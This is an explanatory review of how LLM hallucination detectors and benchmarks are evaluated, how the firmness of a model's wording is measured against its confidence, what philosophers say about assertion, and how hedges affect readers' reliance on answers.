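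Wrong answers in these tests tended to be longer than right ones, so the researchers tried using length as a detector. They gave the models five example answers for format and used the judge's labels. The average length of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. The gap was larger for Llama, where length had an AUROC of 0.721 and semantic entropy had 0.773.

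Some complicated detectors may largely be measuring answer length. Eigenscore, which measures variation in a model's internal states across repeated answers, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Length can be a clue to hallucination, but it can't identify which claim in a biography is false, and asking for shorter answers could easily change it.

Answer length also distorts the test when labels are based on word overlap, because a long answer gets a low F1 score even if it is right. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC on search questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no new claims.

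The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* labels refusals as hallucinations, so a detector gets credit for flagging "I don't know", which any reader can recognize as a refusal. Scoring refusals separately would avoid this.

### When the benchmark gives the answer away

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six benchmarks. In four of these, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector that reads internal states can learn differences in their wording. On one of the four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model.

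That comparison uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. Better evidence of the problem comes from a rerun of the researchers' own probe, which scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

Some detectors still worked on freely written answers. On HaluBench, one of the other two benchmarks, two probes trained on labelled examples each averaged 0.88 across 12 models, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. On RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved documents, both probes scored slightly below 0.5. The claim that no method beats chance on RAGTruth is doubtful, because the range in the paper's text is 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods, but its results table has one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

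### When language models do the grading

Language models can grade answers without counting words, but their labels depend on their instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared seven judges on questions with short reference answers. Judges asked whether an answer was faithful to the reference often labelled correct answers as hallucinations. If the reference is just "1938", for example, such a judge might reject "1938, at a ceremony in Vienna" because the reference doesn't mention Vienna. Telling judges to distinguish details the reference omits from details it contradicts greatly reduced this bias for most of them.

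Using a language model for both grading and detection can also make the detector look better than it is, probably because the grader and the detector make some of the same mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found this bias by comparing model-written labels with clean ones.

The same study found that five detectors did worse on long source texts. A judge's F1 score fell from 0.712 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and a detector trained on labelled examples fell from 0.725 to 0.504. A benchmark of short passages would not reveal this weakness.

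A detector that works well on one model may not work well on another. Cherif tested six detectors on small models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and three of the detectors gave correct answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones. Reversing the scores would fix the ranking, but users would need labelled answers from their own model to know whether to reverse them.

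## How is the strength of a claim measured?

Most of the detectors described so far ignore how firmly a claim is worded, so adding "possibly" doesn't change its score. To find errors of commitment, researchers need one number for how firm the wording is and another for how firm it should be.

### From counting hedges to predicting what a reader would believe

The crudest measure counts hedge words from a fixed list. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier method of this kind in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. Other early work recorded only whether a claim had a hedge. Both approaches treat "almost certainly 1921" and "conceivably 1921" alike. Relying on a word list can even get the direction of a phrase's effect wrong. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) give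 a prompt example that begins "I'm almost certain I'm wrong, but maybe", where "almost certain" makes the claim weaker.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced decisiveness as a reader's estimate:

decisiveness of a claim = Pr(the claim is true | the question and the answer)

The reader has to ignore outside knowledge, so "Paris may possibly be the capital of France" has low decisiveness, although nearly everyone knows that Paris is the capital. In practice, the reader is a language model that scores each claim from 0 to 1, with scored sample sentences in its prompt.

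Researchers can also train a model to rate how assertive a text is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) collected 800 texts from five sources, including Reddit debates, newspaper comments and science writing. Fourteen people rated the texts for assertiveness, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the ratings. The fine-tuned model's squared error was less than half that of earlier methods, one of which relied on a list of hedging and certainty words.

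### How closely do model judges match people?

A model judge's scores for common phrases can be very close to the typical reader's. The human figures below come from Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of the probabilities people attach to such phrases. Liu and Cohan had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 110 sentences for each phrase.

| Phrase | Median reader | Middle half of readers | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
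| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.90 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.68 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probably not | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Almost no chance | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.03 |

Averages can hide a lot of noise, though. Yona and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 and found general agreement. But when *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2024 scoring method on 300 individual answers, the scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21. *MetaFaith*'s own prompt reached 0.67. A judge whose scores for "probably" range from 0.4 to 1 can still average 0.7, but it would be of little use for checking a single claim.

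*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 on short answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this agreement may come from the prompt, because its sample scores are taken from studies of how people interpret hedges.

Longer texts are harder to score. On the 800 texts that Ghafouri and colleagues collected, Liu and Cohan found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the average human rating, compared with 0.62 for the newer Gemini 3 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5. More capable models evidently don't always rate tone better. But individual human raters' scores had a correlation of only about 0.7 with the average, so the best model was roughly as close to the consensus as a typical rater.

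### The faithfulness score

The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues compares the decisiveness of each claim with the model's intrinsic confidence in it. For an answer with n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

A score of 1 means the wording of every claim matches the model's confidence. The score measures faithful uncertainty, not whether the answer agrees with a source document. For the answer about Edda Korvath, suppose a reader assigns a probability of 1 to each firm claim and 0.4 to the claim with "possibly". The model's intrinsic confidence in each claim comes from the 20 repeated answers.

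| | Claim | Truth | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in Graz | True | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Doctorate in 1921 | True | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Medal in 1934 | False | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Supervisor possibly Jonas Wrede | False | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | First to isolate solvarine | False | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.4, so the score is 1 − 1.4/5 = 0.72. A check that flags gaps above 0.5 would flag only claims 2 and 3. Claim 2 is true, but its wording is too certain for a guess. Claim 4 passes because its hedge matches the model's uncertainty, and claim 5 passes because the model's answer never changes. A check against a reliable reference work would flag claims 3, 4 and 5, so claim 3, the medal date, is the only one that both checks flag.

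The formula ignores whether a claim is too strong or too weak. If the model had put "possibly" before all five claims, the gaps would be 0.6, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. These also add up to 1.4, so the score would still be 0.72, but the answer would now understate the two claims the model is sure of instead of overstating two others. Anyone using the score to improve a model should therefore also look at the signed gaps.

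### What counts as a good score for a model?

Averaging this score over many answers would favour models that rarely change their answers. If a model never hedges, its average score equals its mean confidence, so a model with a mean confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9 without expressing any doubt. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each group, and then average the ten results. They call this measure conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

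A model that is always firm gets a cMFG of 0.5, because its gaps range evenly from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence. However, other uninformative strategies do better. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, and all ten groups contain answers, then approximately

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
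|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that put "probably" before every answer would score 0.71, but readers couldn't tell which answers to doubt. A model that chose its decisiveness uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore only mean that a model hedges more often. Researchers also need to report how closely decisiveness follows confidence across answers to show that the hedges are informative.

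### The first results, in 2024

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure, and on real Google searches. With a plain prompt, the models never hedged, and their cMFG scores were 0.52 to 0.57. When told to hedge uncertain answers, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA, and GPT-4 scored 0.63 on it when the prompt also included examples. All other scores were below 0.6.

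Putting "probably" before every answer would earn a score at least as high as the best of these. Decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence, as the models sometimes hedged answers they had high confidence in and stated guesses firmly. The scores also leave out questions the models declined to answer, whose share rose from 1% to 10% when the models were instructed to hedge.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied longer explanations. They asked GPT-4 to judge whether political statements were true, explain its verdict and give an uncertainty score. They used this score to estimate GPT-4's confidence, whereas the formula above uses repeated answers. They then scored the assertiveness of the explanations with a model they had trained, and found that it correlated with confidence at only 0.3.

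They then had 467 people in the United States each rate four explanations for assertiveness. The trained model's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.59, and GPT-4's confidence at only 0.15.

The way the researchers prepared the explanations affects both figures. For each original, GPT-4o wrote a more assertive version and a less assertive one, so the wording changed while the confidence stayed the same. This makes a weak link between confidence and wording almost inevitable. It also makes assertiveness easier to predict, because the three versions differ so much. Among the original explanations alone, the correlation with human ratings was 0.19 for confidence and 0.40 for the trained model's scores. The link between confidence and wording is still weak there, but the trained model looks less impressive.

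### MetaFaith

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues extended the tests to 16 models and 10 sets of questions. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple instructions for each set, they rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. No single wording was best for every model.

Some individual scores were far below 0.5, such as 0.13 for Tulu 3 70B on multiple-choice knowledge questions. These low scores may reflect the calculation more than the wording. Gani and colleagues point out that when a model's confidence stays within a narrow range, many of the ten groups are empty, and the score depends on how researchers treat the empty groups.

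Two methods designed to align confidence with accuracy made the wording of answers match the model's confidence less closely. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini's score for this match fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with one method and to 0.13 with the other. A third method, temperature scaling, had mixed effects. A method can therefore improve calibration without improving the match between wording and confidence.

The remedy in *MetaFaith* draws on metacognition, the psychological term for awareness of one's own thinking. One model writes system prompts that instruct another to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. One such prompt describes the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity". These prompts improved cMFG by up to 61%, and human raters preferred the resulting answers over answers to a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time.

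The human preference matters because cMFG alone would also reward indiscriminate hedging. A prompt like this may teach a model only to imitate careful hedging. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of using its own confidence.

### Do newer models use hedges consistently?

A model might use hedges in an unusual but consistent way. If its confidence were always 0.9 when it used "perhaps", a reader could learn to interpret the word. Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged each model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences containing it. The table shows some of these averages for Qwen3-32B.

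| Hedge | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Science exams (SciQ) | Spotting hallucinations (HaluEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The model's confidence was higher when it used "possibly" in a science answer than when it used "probably" in an answer about an obscure fact. A reader who had learned what its hedges meant on one kind of question would misread them on another. Predicting GPT-5's confidence from its hedges gave a typical error of 0.11 on questions like those used to fit the prediction and 0.26 on a different kind.

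Most models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. GPT-5's rankings on different sets of questions correlated at 0.83 when "no hedge" was included as an option, and at 0.33 when it wasn't. The models' wording apparently separates "sure" from "less sure" much more reliably than it separates degrees of doubt.

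Some of the unnecessary hedging may come from the instruction to "provide only your hedged answer". In one case, GPT-5 wrote "It was likely Brent" although none of its repeated answers contradicted this. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to their usual behaviour.

Gani and colleagues studied open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 that write out long reasoning before answering, and scored each step of that reasoning. Training on long reasoning made the models sound more hesitant without making them less confident. On graduate-level questions, a Qwen2.5 7B model's average decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence, estimated from its internal states and token probabilities, barely changed (0.91 and 0.93). Instructions that had helped ordinary models made almost no difference to faithfulness.

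A phrase like "wait, maybe not" in the middle of reasoning may be the start of a check, so it isn't necessarily an error of commitment. The phrase matters more if users read the reasoning to judge how much to trust the answer.

Whether a text's decisiveness appears to match the model's confidence also depends on how researchers estimate that confidence. Across whole passages of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling.

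### A single direction for expressed doubt

Ji and colleagues looked for expressed doubt inside the network. Their "verbal uncertainty" is one minus decisiveness, averaged over several answers to a question. An answer such as "I don't know" counts as highly uncertain. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found the direction in three steps:

1. Ask many factual questions, with an instruction to express uncertainty, and have a judge score the answers.
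2. Take the questions with the most and the least uncertain answers, and record the hidden state at the last token of each question.
3. Subtract the average hidden state of the "certain" group from that of the "uncertain" group, and scale the result to a length of 1.

This gives one direction for each layer. From the middle layers onwards, the two groups were clearly separate, and directions from three different sets of questions were very similar. Adding the direction to the hidden states made the models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found with trivia questions also worked on the other two sets. These results are good evidence that the direction influences wording, at least in short answers.

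Expressed doubt was only moderately related to semantic entropy. For Llama, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but just 0.05 on PopQA.

### The mismatch as a detector

If a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, a firm answer is likely to be wrong. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty. The table shows the AUROC for semantic entropy alone, then for the two together.

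| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.792 → 0.797 | 0.715 → 0.730 | 0.722 → 0.747 |
| NQ-Open | 0.653 → 0.660 | 0.645 → 0.690 | 0.567 → 0.624 |
| PopQA | 0.712 → 0.757 | 0.660 → 0.738 | 0.534 → 0.754 |

Adding verbal uncertainty helped in every case, but for Llama the gain was negligible except on PopQA. Refusals may explain much of this pattern. Ji and colleagues count a refusal as "not a hallucination", and a model that always refuses a question has low semantic entropy but high verbal uncertainty, so part of the gain could come from recognising refusals. Llama refused 43% of PopQA questions and only 5% of TriviaQA questions. Testing the detector only on questions the model answered would show how much of the gain remains without refusals.

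Probes can predict both numbers from the question alone, which avoids repeated sampling. For Llama, the AUROC using the probes was 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.748 on PopQA, but only 0.572 on NQ-Open.

### Steering a model to sound less sure

Ji and colleagues also used the direction to change the wording. When their detector flagged an answer, they generated it again while adding the direction to the hidden states. The strength of the push depended on the mismatch:

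strength = semantic entropy (rescaled) − verbal uncertainty, limited to between 0 and a set maximum

The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the three sets. Hedged errors were rare before steering.

| Model | Firm errors | Hedged errors after steering | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
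| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Ji and colleagues wanted the models to express degrees of doubt rather than refuse to answer. This worked only partly for Llama 3.1 8B. Its firm errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, but its hedged errors rose by only about 3.4, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from refusals. Qwen came closer to the aim because more of its firm errors became hedged ones. All four models lost few right answers.

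In a control experiment, some of the effect depended little on the direction chosen. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B in random directions reduced firm errors from 32.4% to about 28%, more than two fifths of the improvement from the real direction. On TriviaQA, random directions did almost as well (20.1% compared with 19.0%).

Steering can't help with the solvarine claim, because its semantic entropy is 0, which makes the steering strength 0 too. For claims on which the model's answers vary, Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that matching words to confidence should be easier than detecting falsehoods, because it requires only the model's own confidence and no facts about the world.

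### Readers who disagree about a hedge

No single score fits all readers. In the survey, a quarter of people took "we believe" to mean a probability of 0.65 or less, and another quarter took it to mean 0.85 or more. If a model's confidence is 0.75, the phrase is right for the median reader but off by at least 0.10 for half of all readers. Small differences in faithfulness scores therefore mean little for any particular reader.

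Ghafouri and colleagues note that interpretation also varies with expertise and subject, and Liu and Cohan add that people in different cultures and languages use hedges differently. The human ratings behind these tests are mostly or entirely of English texts, so a judge that scores English hedges well would need to be compared again with native speakers of another language before anyone relied on it in that language.

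Numbers such as "70% sure" are less ambiguous than words such as "probably", and models can give them fairly accurately. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between Claude Opus 4.6's confidence and its accuracy was about 7 percentage points. But you can't tell from a number why the model is unsure. It might give 40% because "supervisor" could mean several things, in which case the question needs to be clearer, or because it doesn't remember who the supervisor was, in which case it needs to search.

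### Doubt without hedging words

A writer can also express doubt by offering alternatives or being less specific. Yona and colleagues left such cases out of their 2024 measurements, although their definition of decisiveness could cover them. Suppose that 8 of the 20 repeated answers date Korvath's doctorate to 1921, 6 to 1922 and 6 to 1920. The model could then write any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Repeated answers that agree | Intrinsic confidence |
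|---|---|---|
| She completed her doctorate in 1921 | 8 of 20 | 0.4 |
| She completed her doctorate in 1921 or 1922 | 14 of 20 | 0.7 |
| She completed her doctorate in the early 1920s | 20 of 20 | 1.0 |

None of these sentences contains a hedge, so counting hedge words would rate them the same. But the last one is true, and its firm wording fully matches the model's confidence because the content is less specific. Yona and colleagues asked models to be less specific when unsure, but the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54.

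The score for the middle sentence depends on how the extractor splits it into claims. If the extractor lists a single firm claim that one of the two years is right, the decisiveness is 1, the intrinsic confidence is 0.7 and the gap is 0.3. If it lists 1921 as a separate claim, a reader might give that claim a probability of 0.5, while the model's confidence in it is 0.4, so the gap is only 0.1.

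## Is a hedged falsehood still a hallucination?

Lena Hask supervised Edda Korvath, so the model's claim that her supervisor was "possibly Jonas Wrede" is false, but the model didn't state it as a fact. Researchers who count every false claim as a hallucination would include it, while those who reserve the word for confident errors would not. The choice of definition changes reported hallucination rates and determines whether a developer gets any credit for teaching a model to hedge. That choice also depends on what a speaker needs before making a firm claim, which philosophers have debated for decades.

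### What entitles a speaker to make a firm claim?

Most philosophical theories of assertion, the act of claiming that something is the case, imply that an assertion can be faulty even if it is true. For example, the model stated firmly that Korvath completed her doctorate in 1921. This is right, but the model gave other years in 12 of 20 repeated answers, so the correct answer was a lucky guess.

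Paul Grice, who described the unspoken rules of conversation, held that speakers should try to say what is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes two narrower rules he derived from this, one against saying what you believe to be false and one against saying "that for which you lack adequate evidence". Stating a guess flatly as "1921" breaks the second rule. "Possibly 1921" needs much less evidence, so a hedge can make a guess acceptable.

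Timothy Williamson proposed a stricter rule in 1996, the knowledge norm, under which people should assert only what they know. A guess stated as fact breaks this rule even when it is right. Williamson's evidence comes from how people talk. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to a flat statement, even if the speaker never mentioned knowing. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, although it could be true. And it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket has lost before either of you has seen the result, however small its chance of winning.

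The lottery example is a problem for measuring the strength of claims with probabilities. If a model gives the same answer 99 times out of 100, its intrinsic confidence is 0.99, and a flat statement of that answer counts as an almost perfect match under the faithfulness score. Under Williamson's rule, a high probability is not enough to justify the flat statement. But some philosophers reject his judgment about lotteries and think the flat statement can be acceptable.

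According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Robert Brandom treats assertion as a social commitment that obliges the speaker to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and entitles listeners to assert whatever follows from it. Someone who guessed "1921" has no good answer to "How do you know?" and would have to withdraw the claim. In an older account by Charles Peirce, the speaker instead accepts blame if the claim turns out to be false, so someone who guessed correctly would not be blamed.

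Some other philosophers require only that the claim be true, while others require only that the speaker have good reasons for it. The next table compares the accounts on the lucky guess and on a well-founded but false claim. In the second case, you tell a friend that you have a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just stolen it.

| Account | Test for a firm claim | Lucky guess about the doctorate | "I have a cat at home" |
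|---|---|---|---|
| Grice | Speaker tries to be truthful and has adequate evidence | Fails | Passes |
| Knowledge norm | Speaker knows it | Fails | Fails |
| Truth norm | It is true | Passes | Fails |
| Justification norm | Speaker has good reasons to believe it | Fails | Passes |
| Brandom | Speaker can defend it if challenged | Fails | Passes until someone reports the theft |

Defenders of the knowledge and truth norms usually reply that the claim about the cat breaks the rule but is excusable.

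Experiments with ordinary speakers have given mixed results. In early studies by Turri, most people thought that a speaker should not make a well-founded claim that was false. When people in later studies were asked whether such a claim was permissible or appropriate, most said it was, though they didn't accept a claim based on a hunch. Marsili and Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which can mean either what would achieve the speaker's aim or what the rules allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the newer studies as stronger but the question as still open. If the newer studies are right, people judge a firm claim largely by the speaker's grounds for it, which supports treating a claim's strength separately from its truth.

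### What a hedge changes

"Her supervisor was possibly Jonas Wrede" has two readings. It may mean that Wrede was her supervisor, put forward with less commitment than usual, in which case its content is false. Or it may mean only that Wrede could have been her supervisor, given what the speaker knows, which might be true.

Marsili (2024) argues in *The definition of assertion* that to assert a proposition, a speaker must explicitly present it as true as well as commit to it. By this test, the hedged sentence arguably doesn't assert that Wrede was the supervisor. A hedged falsehood would then be both weaker than a firm one and a different kind of act.

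But if hedged claims are only about what is possible, they are almost impossible to refute, because nearly anything is possible as far as a badly informed speaker knows. A fact-checker has good reason to ignore the hedge when judging the content, since the reader wants to know who supervised Korvath.

### Can a language model assert anything?

These theories were written for people, and some philosophers doubt that they apply to language models. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a model's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. They think ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which, unlike "hard" bullshit, involves no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing. They also object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that the model normally perceives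 the world and occasionally misperceives it.

On this view, the lucky guess about the doctorate is no better than the wrong date for the medal, because the same process produced both. A hedge wouldn't automatically help either, since the model could have produced "possibly" as just another plausible word.

One reply is that indifference to truth describes training on raw text better than it describes a finished assistant. Developers also use training methods that penalise false outputs, and probes can detect some information about errors in a model's internal states. If a model's hedges depend on that information, they reflect more than what sounds plausible.

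Another dispute concerns responsibility. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world and be open to sanctions from others. They think a model trained for accuracy may meet the first condition but not the second. This fits the accounts of Peirce and Brandom, since a chatbot can produce a defence of its claim but loses nothing if the defence fails.

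The case for hedging holds whether or not a model's sentences are assertions, because readers can treat them as assertions, and experiments show that they often do.

### The argument for counting only confident errors

Yona and colleagues define hallucinations as confident errors, meaning incorrect information without appropriate qualification. They call an error with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Their argument covers short factual questions with clear answers, mainly when the model has no search tool. It has four premises:

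1. Models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to remove only the wrong ones.
2. If every error counts as a hallucination, a model can therefore avoid hallucinating only by withholding many right answers.
3. A hedge keeps those answers available and warns the reader that they may be wrong.
4. Matching a model's wording to its own confidence is feasible, because it requires no access to the truth.

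The first premise is a conjecture, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Besides the AUROC figures, they cite results from SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 benchmark of short factual questions. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the more cautious ones gave fewer right answers. No model combined few errors with many right answers. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess to misbehaviour. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules but not hallucinations, as one would expect if they had no internal record of those errors.

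Critics could answer that the models do represent the truth and that researchers need better probes to find it. Yona and colleagues support the search for better probes but doubt that a single representation covers every obscure fact. If better probes separated right answers from wrong ones, there would be less need to choose between hedging an answer and withholding it.

Yona and colleagues illustrate the second and third premises with answers in which a model is 60% confident. If the model is well calibrated, 60 out of 100 such answers are right. Withholding all 100 avoids 40 errors but loses the 60 right answers, whereas hedging them keeps the right answers and attaches a warning to the errors.

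This example assumes calibration, which the fourth premise doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model's repeated answers support a claim 60% of the time, but only 30% of such claims are right. "More likely than not" would match the model's confidence and still mislead the reader. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If confidence estimated from repeated answers has the same bias, hedges that match it will be too weak on hard questions, where readers most need them.

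The problem is easier to fix than imperfect discrimination because a developer can correct average confidence using questions with known answers, without identifying each error. But the correction still requires some access to the truth, so the fourth premise establishes only that honest hedges are feasible, and useful hedges require more.

For Yona and colleagues, "I am confident" should tell the reader that the model would probably give the same answer again, but most readers will presumably take it to mean that the answer is probably right. The model consistently answers that Korvath was the first to isolate solvarine, so it could say "I am confident" in the first sense even though the claim is false.

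Teaching models to hedge correctly is feasible in principle but difficult, because the right training examples depend on what the model knows at the time. If an example says "I don't know" about a fact the model has already learned, it trains the model to express false doubt. Yona and colleagues call this problem the bootstrapping paradox.

### Do hedges change what readers do?

The 2024 paper *Relying on the Unreliable* warned that people could rely too heavily on wrong answers when models fail to convey uncertainty. The argument for hedging depends on evidence that hedges reduce this reliance.

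Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the web. One group had no AI system, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the eight answers were right. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

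People who used the system and never saw a hedge gave the same answer as the system 80.9% of the time. People without the system gave that answer 58.4% of the time, without having seen it. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The group without the system got 74.2% right, so even first-person hedges only brought accuracy back to roughly what people achieved without this very unreliable system.

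The next table gives the estimated percentage of participants' final answers that were correct, separately for questions the system got right and questions it got wrong.

| What participants saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| System that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, firm answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
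| General group, firm answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The last column shows that wrong answers from the system that never hedged cut accuracy by about 32 percentage points compared with having no system, while wrong answers with a first-person hedge cut it by about 13. Hedged falsehoods therefore did much less harm than firm ones, but they still did harm.

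The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges in this experiment carried no information about which answers were wrong. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. It therefore helps only if more than 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%, of the hedged answers are wrong. For general hedges, the break-even point is about 43%. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, so the exact percentages mean little, but they illustrate why hedges should go on the answers most likely to be wrong.

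The two kinds of hedge also differ in meaning. "I'm not sure who supervised Korvath" describes the model, while "It's not clear who supervised Korvath" describes the evidence and is false if a standard reference work names Lena Hask. A badly chosen hedge can therefore add a factual error. Participants seem to have noticed the difference. In the general group, 51.5% attributed the hedges to conflicting evidence or a hard question, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. Only 7.4% of the general group blamed the system's own limits, compared with 20.7% of the first-person group. Microsoft's design guidance now recommends first-person hedges, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

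### Readers who know what to doubt but not what to believe

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell which of a language model's answers are right. Across their main experiments, 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely.

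When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence scores reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The confidence scores therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge may therefore have less effect at the start of a long, fluent explanation than on its own.

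Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of matched wording by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The simulation used existing data, so no group of readers used a model that hedged faithfully.

When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at judging when to doubt the model, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

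Participants in the medical study could search the web themselves, and they reported doing so for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of firm answers. Hedges are probably most useful to readers who can check the answers.

But some displays of uncertainty may discourage checking, and a detailed display isn't necessarily safer than a plain one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing uncertainty shown for single tokens, for relations within an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking tokens increased agreement with the AI. When relations were marked, participants clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and reported relying more on the AI, though they didn't agree with it more often. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

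### Objections and replies

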